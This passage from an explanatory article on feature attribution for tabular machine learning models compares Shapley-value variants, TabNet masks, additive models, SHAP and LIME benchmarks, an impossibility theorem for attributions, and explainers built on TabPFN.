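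*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another approach for users who know which columns influence which. If a change in one column would cause a change in another, the method also counts that indirect effect and can report it separately. A loan applicant who wants to know which entries the bank's model used should get independent values, while an investigator looking for discrimination through correlated columns needs conditional ones.

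### Tests with known columns

Frye and colleagues also compared the two kinds of filling on artificial data with a known answer. The data had 10,000 rows of 20 numbers each. In 99% of rows, all 20 numbers lay near 0 or all lay near 1. In the remaining rows, the first five lay near the opposite value from the other 15. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding unusual rows, identified these outliers perfectly. An explanation counted as correct if it gave the first five columns the five highest attribution values.

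With independent filling, a quarter of explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. These errors arise because mixing a row of zeros with a row of ones creates a new outlier. Conditional filling had a much lower error rate at every noise level. However, Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of their data, whereas users of real tables have to estimate it. The test also assumes that the forest relied on the five columns that made the rows unusual.

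Another test of the conditional values, this time without a planted answer, predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. A separate random forest was trained on each of the 1,024 subsets of columns to calculate how much accuracy each column added on average. The results matched the conditional values of a single forest trained on all ten columns. This supports using conditional filling to find predictive columns, but a particular model doesn't necessarily use every predictive column.

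### Masks and additive models

Some models produce column scores as part of their prediction. TabNet, a neural network for tables, works in several steps, each with a mask that gives every column a weight for the row being predicted. The masks often overlap and spread their weight over many columns, so Si, Cheng and colleagues (2024) changed the training in *InterpreTabNet* to make them sparser. Their network draws each mask from a probability distribution that favours selecting one column, and a term in the training objective rewards differences between the masks. They choose the strength of this term by checking how many columns stand out, how strongly, and whether accuracy remains competitive.

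InterpreTabNet was more accurate than TabNet on four of seven datasets, for example 87.4% against 85.6% on census incomes. It was 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate on the other three. Both networks learned so little on Higgs, a two-class dataset from particle physics, that their masks there can't explain much. They reached only 53% accuracy, compared with 73% for XGBoost.

Sparser masks are easier to read but not necessarily more faithful. A mask weight shows how much of a column enters a step, but later layers may discard the column or use it to lower the class score. The mask also depends on the row's values. If the network uses income for applicants from one country and debt for everyone else, the country column can have a weight of zero in every mask even though changing it would change the prediction.

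Some evidence suggests that internal weights can identify useful columns. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) examined TabPFN, a transformer for tables, on data with two informative columns among random ones. Both the attention weights and the SHAP values singled out the two informative columns and ranked the same one higher. But the study didn't test TabNet's masks, and its test was easy because the other columns contained only noise. A harder test would include a useless column that closely resembles a useful one.

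Additive models avoid the gap between scores and computation. They calculate

$$f(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_M(x_M)$$

where $b$ is a constant and each term depends on one column. A reader can plot the term for age as a curve and list one number for each type of employment. This also answers the question that a Grad-CAM map leaves open, whether an age of 40 instead of 34 would have changed the result. With independent filling, a column's SHAP value is simply its term minus the term's average over all rows.

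However, a purely additive model can't represent effects that depend on two columns together, such as a debt that matters only at low incomes. Modellers can add terms for selected pairs of columns, and these terms remain readable if there are few of them. Correlated columns are still a problem, because with the identical columns A and B, training could assign the whole effect to either term or split it between them without changing the predictions.

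### Wine, wheat and irises

Kuszewska and Charytanowicz (2026), in *Comparative analysis of interpretable artificial intelligence methods*, compared Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME on images, but only SHAP and LIME on tables. They don't explain why they left out Grad-CAM, which could have run on the one-dimensional convolutional networks they used for two of the three tables, because those networks have feature maps.

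The networks rated 1,599 red wines using 11 chemical measurements, with 86% accuracy, and identified three wheat varieties from grain measurements, with 96% accuracy. A random forest classified all 150 flowers in the Iris dataset correctly. Each table cell gives the SHAP result, then the LIME result.

| | Iris | Wine | Wheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 0.150 / 0.023 | 3.005 / 0.240 | 0.720 / 0.138 |
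| Fidelity | 0.881 / 0.961 | 0.521 / 0.350 | 0.671 / 0.557 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.930 / 0.930 | 0.511 / 0.287 | 0.589 / 0.347 |
| Sufficiency | 0.880 / 0.790 | 0.985 / 0.698 | 0.905 / 0.797 |
| Stability | 0.938 / 0.980 | 0.919 / 0.922 | 0.923 / 0.942 |
| Robustness | 0.999 / 0.990 | 0.923 / 0.924 | 0.958 / 0.918 |

Higher is better in every row except the first. This includes sufficiency, although DeYoung and colleagues defined it so that lower is better. SHAP had clearly higher fidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency on both convolutional networks, while LIME was always faster. LIME had higher fidelity on Iris, but the type of model changed along with the dataset, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

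Kuszewska and Charytanowicz conclude that SHAP is more accurate and consistent, "especially for high-dimensional datasets". A table with 11 columns is weak evidence for a claim about high-dimensional data. They don't report how much the results vary between runs, so differences such as 0.919 against 0.922 may be due to chance. It isn't known which columns are important in any of the tables.

They also note that the image heatmaps for wheat highlighted contours, the central groove and asymmetry, while the most important table columns included circumference, groove length and an asymmetry coefficient. This agreement is weak evidence because nearly all the columns describe the grain's size or shape, so almost any ranking would seem to match the heatmaps. Running Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on the two convolutional networks and deleting the columns each method ranked highest would have been more informative.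 The wine network flattens its feature maps before the final layers, so averaging the gradient could well have produced errors like those in the loan example.

### Questions that attributions can't answer

Even a correctly calculated SHAP value may not tell an applicant what to change. Suppose an approval score depends only on income, in units of 10,000, and two lenders use different models:

| Income | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
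|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the rising model | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Score from the peaked model | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With a baseline of zero, SHAP and integrated gradients both give an income of 5 an attribution of 1 in either model, because each model's score is 1 higher at 5 than at zero. But increasing the income further would raise one model's score and lower the other's.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this observation into a general theorem. It has four conditions:

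- The method is complete, so the attributions add up to the score minus the average score over the baseline. It is also linear: if the model is a sum of one-column functions, each column gets what it would get from its own function alone.
- The column can take a continuous range of values around the row's value, and the baseline includes values in that range outside the neighbourhood in question. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the proof extends to columns with more than a few distinct values.
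- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way near the row and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.
- The user relies only on the attribution and has no other information about the model.

Suppose the user wants to tell two kinds of behaviour near the row apart, such as a rising and a falling score. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of recognising one kind over all models that have it, and specificity is the same for the other kind. The theorem states that

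$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee more than guessing does.

The theorem doesn't show that SHAP divides the score incorrectly, and it doesn't cover linear models, for which the attribution does show the direction of the effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the theorem as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but that is a different claim. When columns are correlated, SHAP with conditional filling isn't linear in the theorem's sense, because it gives column B credit in a model that uses only column A. The income example still applies to conditional filling because it has only one column.

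Trained networks might not show the worst-case behaviour, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tables to check. For 20 rows per table, they moved one numeric column at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. In almost all experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying whether to raise or lower a column and whether the column mattered locally. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tables but no better on others. Their advantage makes sense because both describe the model near the row, whereas SHAP also reflects the model's behaviour far from it.

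Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. Suppose the output never changes by more than the column does, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when the column moves by up to 0.05. Their formula gives a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, after five runs at random points, with no false alarms. Testing ten columns that may matter only in combination takes about 20,000 runs. A few extra predictions are therefore more useful than a SHAP value to an applicant who asks about one column.

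### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN is a model pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. A user gives it training rows with their answers and new rows without them, and it predicts the missing answers without further training. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues, 2024) uses this to remove a column from both the training rows and the new ones. Most models would need retraining for every subset of columns to do the same.

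Leaving out one column at a time would make the identical columns A and B both seem useless, as it did with the words "dreadful" and "awful". Shapley values would give each column about 0.25 for a "yes" row.

Kernel SHAP is slow on tabular foundation models, so Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, built ShapPFN, which predicts a constant plus one term per column, so the attributions come with the prediction. Unlike in an ordinary additive model, each term can depend on the whole row, so a reader can't plot it as one curve. During training, they used independent filling, which replaces some columns with values from random rows, and penalised the model if the terms of the remaining columns did not match the resulting average score.

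On 14 small datasets, ShapPFN's terms agreed closely with Kernel SHAP ($R^2$ = 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement). Computing them took 0.06 seconds for 50 rows on average, compared with 610 seconds for Kernel SHAP. Without the penalty, $R^2$ was only 0.18, so terms that add up to the score aren't automatically Shapley values. ShapPFN's average AUC over a larger collection of datasets was 0.848, the same as a similar model without explanations but below TabPFN version 2's 0.872.

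TabPFN can also help explain other models. Conditional filling requires estimating the explained model's average score for every subset of known columns. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) used TabPFN to predict these averages. On a table of shellfish measurements with eight columns, the error was about 3% lower than with the best earlier method, and the calculation took 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, though TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the earlier method on an ordinary one. Marking the other columns as missing in TabPFN's input worked badly, probably because few of its training tables had entirely empty columns.

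TabPFN did worse when the model being explained was a collection of trees, whose scores change in jumps. For a random forest on wine data, the best TabPFN version had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.071 when another random forest estimated the averages, although Olsen and Christensen call TabPFN's disadvantage on tree models slight. TabPFN also remains slow on larger tables. With 14 columns there are 16,384 subsets, and explaining 162 rows took almost three days with the default settings.

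*ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions without access to the model, which can be useful when a company keeps its model secret. For a random forest, it produced 1,000 attributions in 2.3 seconds, while SHAP took 95 seconds. For a small neural network, SHAP was faster. But ExplainerPFN can't distinguish a model that reads only A from one that reads only B, because the two give identical predictions on every row in the table.
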